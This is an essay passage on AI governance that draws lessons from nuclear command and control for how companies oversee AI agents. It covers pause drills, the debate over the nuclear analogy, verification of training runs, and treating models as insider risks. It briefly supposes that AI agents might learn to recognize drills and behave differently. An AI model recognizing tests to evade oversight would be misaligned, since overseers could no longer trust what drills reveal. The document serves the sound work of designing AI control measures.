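AI staff should practise pausing agents first and investigating afterwards, except where an interruption would itself be dangerous. Missile crews need almost the opposite habit of doubting what they see, because acting on a false nuclear alarm could start a war. Pausing agents on a false alarm usually costs little. At about $2.50 an hour for each chip, stopping 10,000 chips for half an hour wastes $12,500. Even one such mistake every day would cost about $4.6 million a year, far less than a stolen model might be worth.

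Drills can fail if staff treat a real alert as another exercise, or if test data enters the live system, as a simulated attack did at NORAD in 1979. A small group outside the response team should know about each drill and be able to call it off. It should also keep the plans from the AI agents, which might otherwise learn to recognize a test.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They mostly concern the early atomic age, strategy between rival powers, treaties and agencies, and safety regulation, not the steps a launch order passes through.

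Critics of the analogy say AI has too many uses to be controlled like a weapon. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that AI and nuclear technology could both do irreversible harm, but argues that AI spreads far faster, so treaties may come too late. Other critics in Hatz's review point out that private companies play a leading role in AI and that there has been no shared shock like Hiroshima.

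These are strong objections to copying nuclear treaties. They are weaker inside one company, where a training run or a change to the monitoring is a specific event, regardless of what customers later do with the model.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because nuclear history also shows what won't work. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that preserved one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Hatz also discusses Ding's research on American cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety. Cooperation on complex technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing secrets. Rivals that wanted to share locks for AI would face the same difficulty. These examples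 justify studying nuclear history, but they don't show that any particular safeguard would work at an AI company.

In 2019, Matthijs Maas drew three lessons for military AI: international norms can slow the spread of a weapon, organized groups of experts can help bring about arms control, and many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents". The sociologist Charles Perrow used that term for failures that arise from ordinary interactions within complex systems. Maas concluded that assurances of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate.

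Maas was writing about weapons, but his third lesson is also a serious challenge to any list of decisions reserved for humans. An executive could approve every sensitive step and still not foresee how thousands of AI agents will affect one another. Her approval is a better safeguard if the company also limits what agents can do together and can stop them quickly.

In June 2026 Anthropic pointed to another difference, writing that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The equipment used for training has many other uses, and a company that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, as evidence that countries can verify a difficult agreement, but warns that such arrangements took decades to build.

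*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of data centres. It argues that with serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI development there within a few years, using special hardware and a data centre that each side had checked. Anthropic also thinks verification is possible in principle, so the two views are compatible. Concealment is in any case mainly a problem between rivals. A company's executives can find out what its own chips are doing, so the difficulty of policing a treaty doesn't justify leaving their own training runs uncontrolled.

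Nadella compares models with employees rather than weapons. He argues that companies should treat them as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malice. Companies have decades of practice at giving insiders only the access they need and recording what they do. He also says that no model should be solely responsible for checking its own work, and warns that using one opaque model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes".

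For everyday permissions, an employee is a better comparison than a missile because, like an AI model, an employee works all day and makes most choices without asking. But an employee can't run as 10,000 copies, and the threat of dismissal or prison discourages many people from abusing their access. A company can't count on either threat to deter a model, so it must rely much more on limiting what the model can access.
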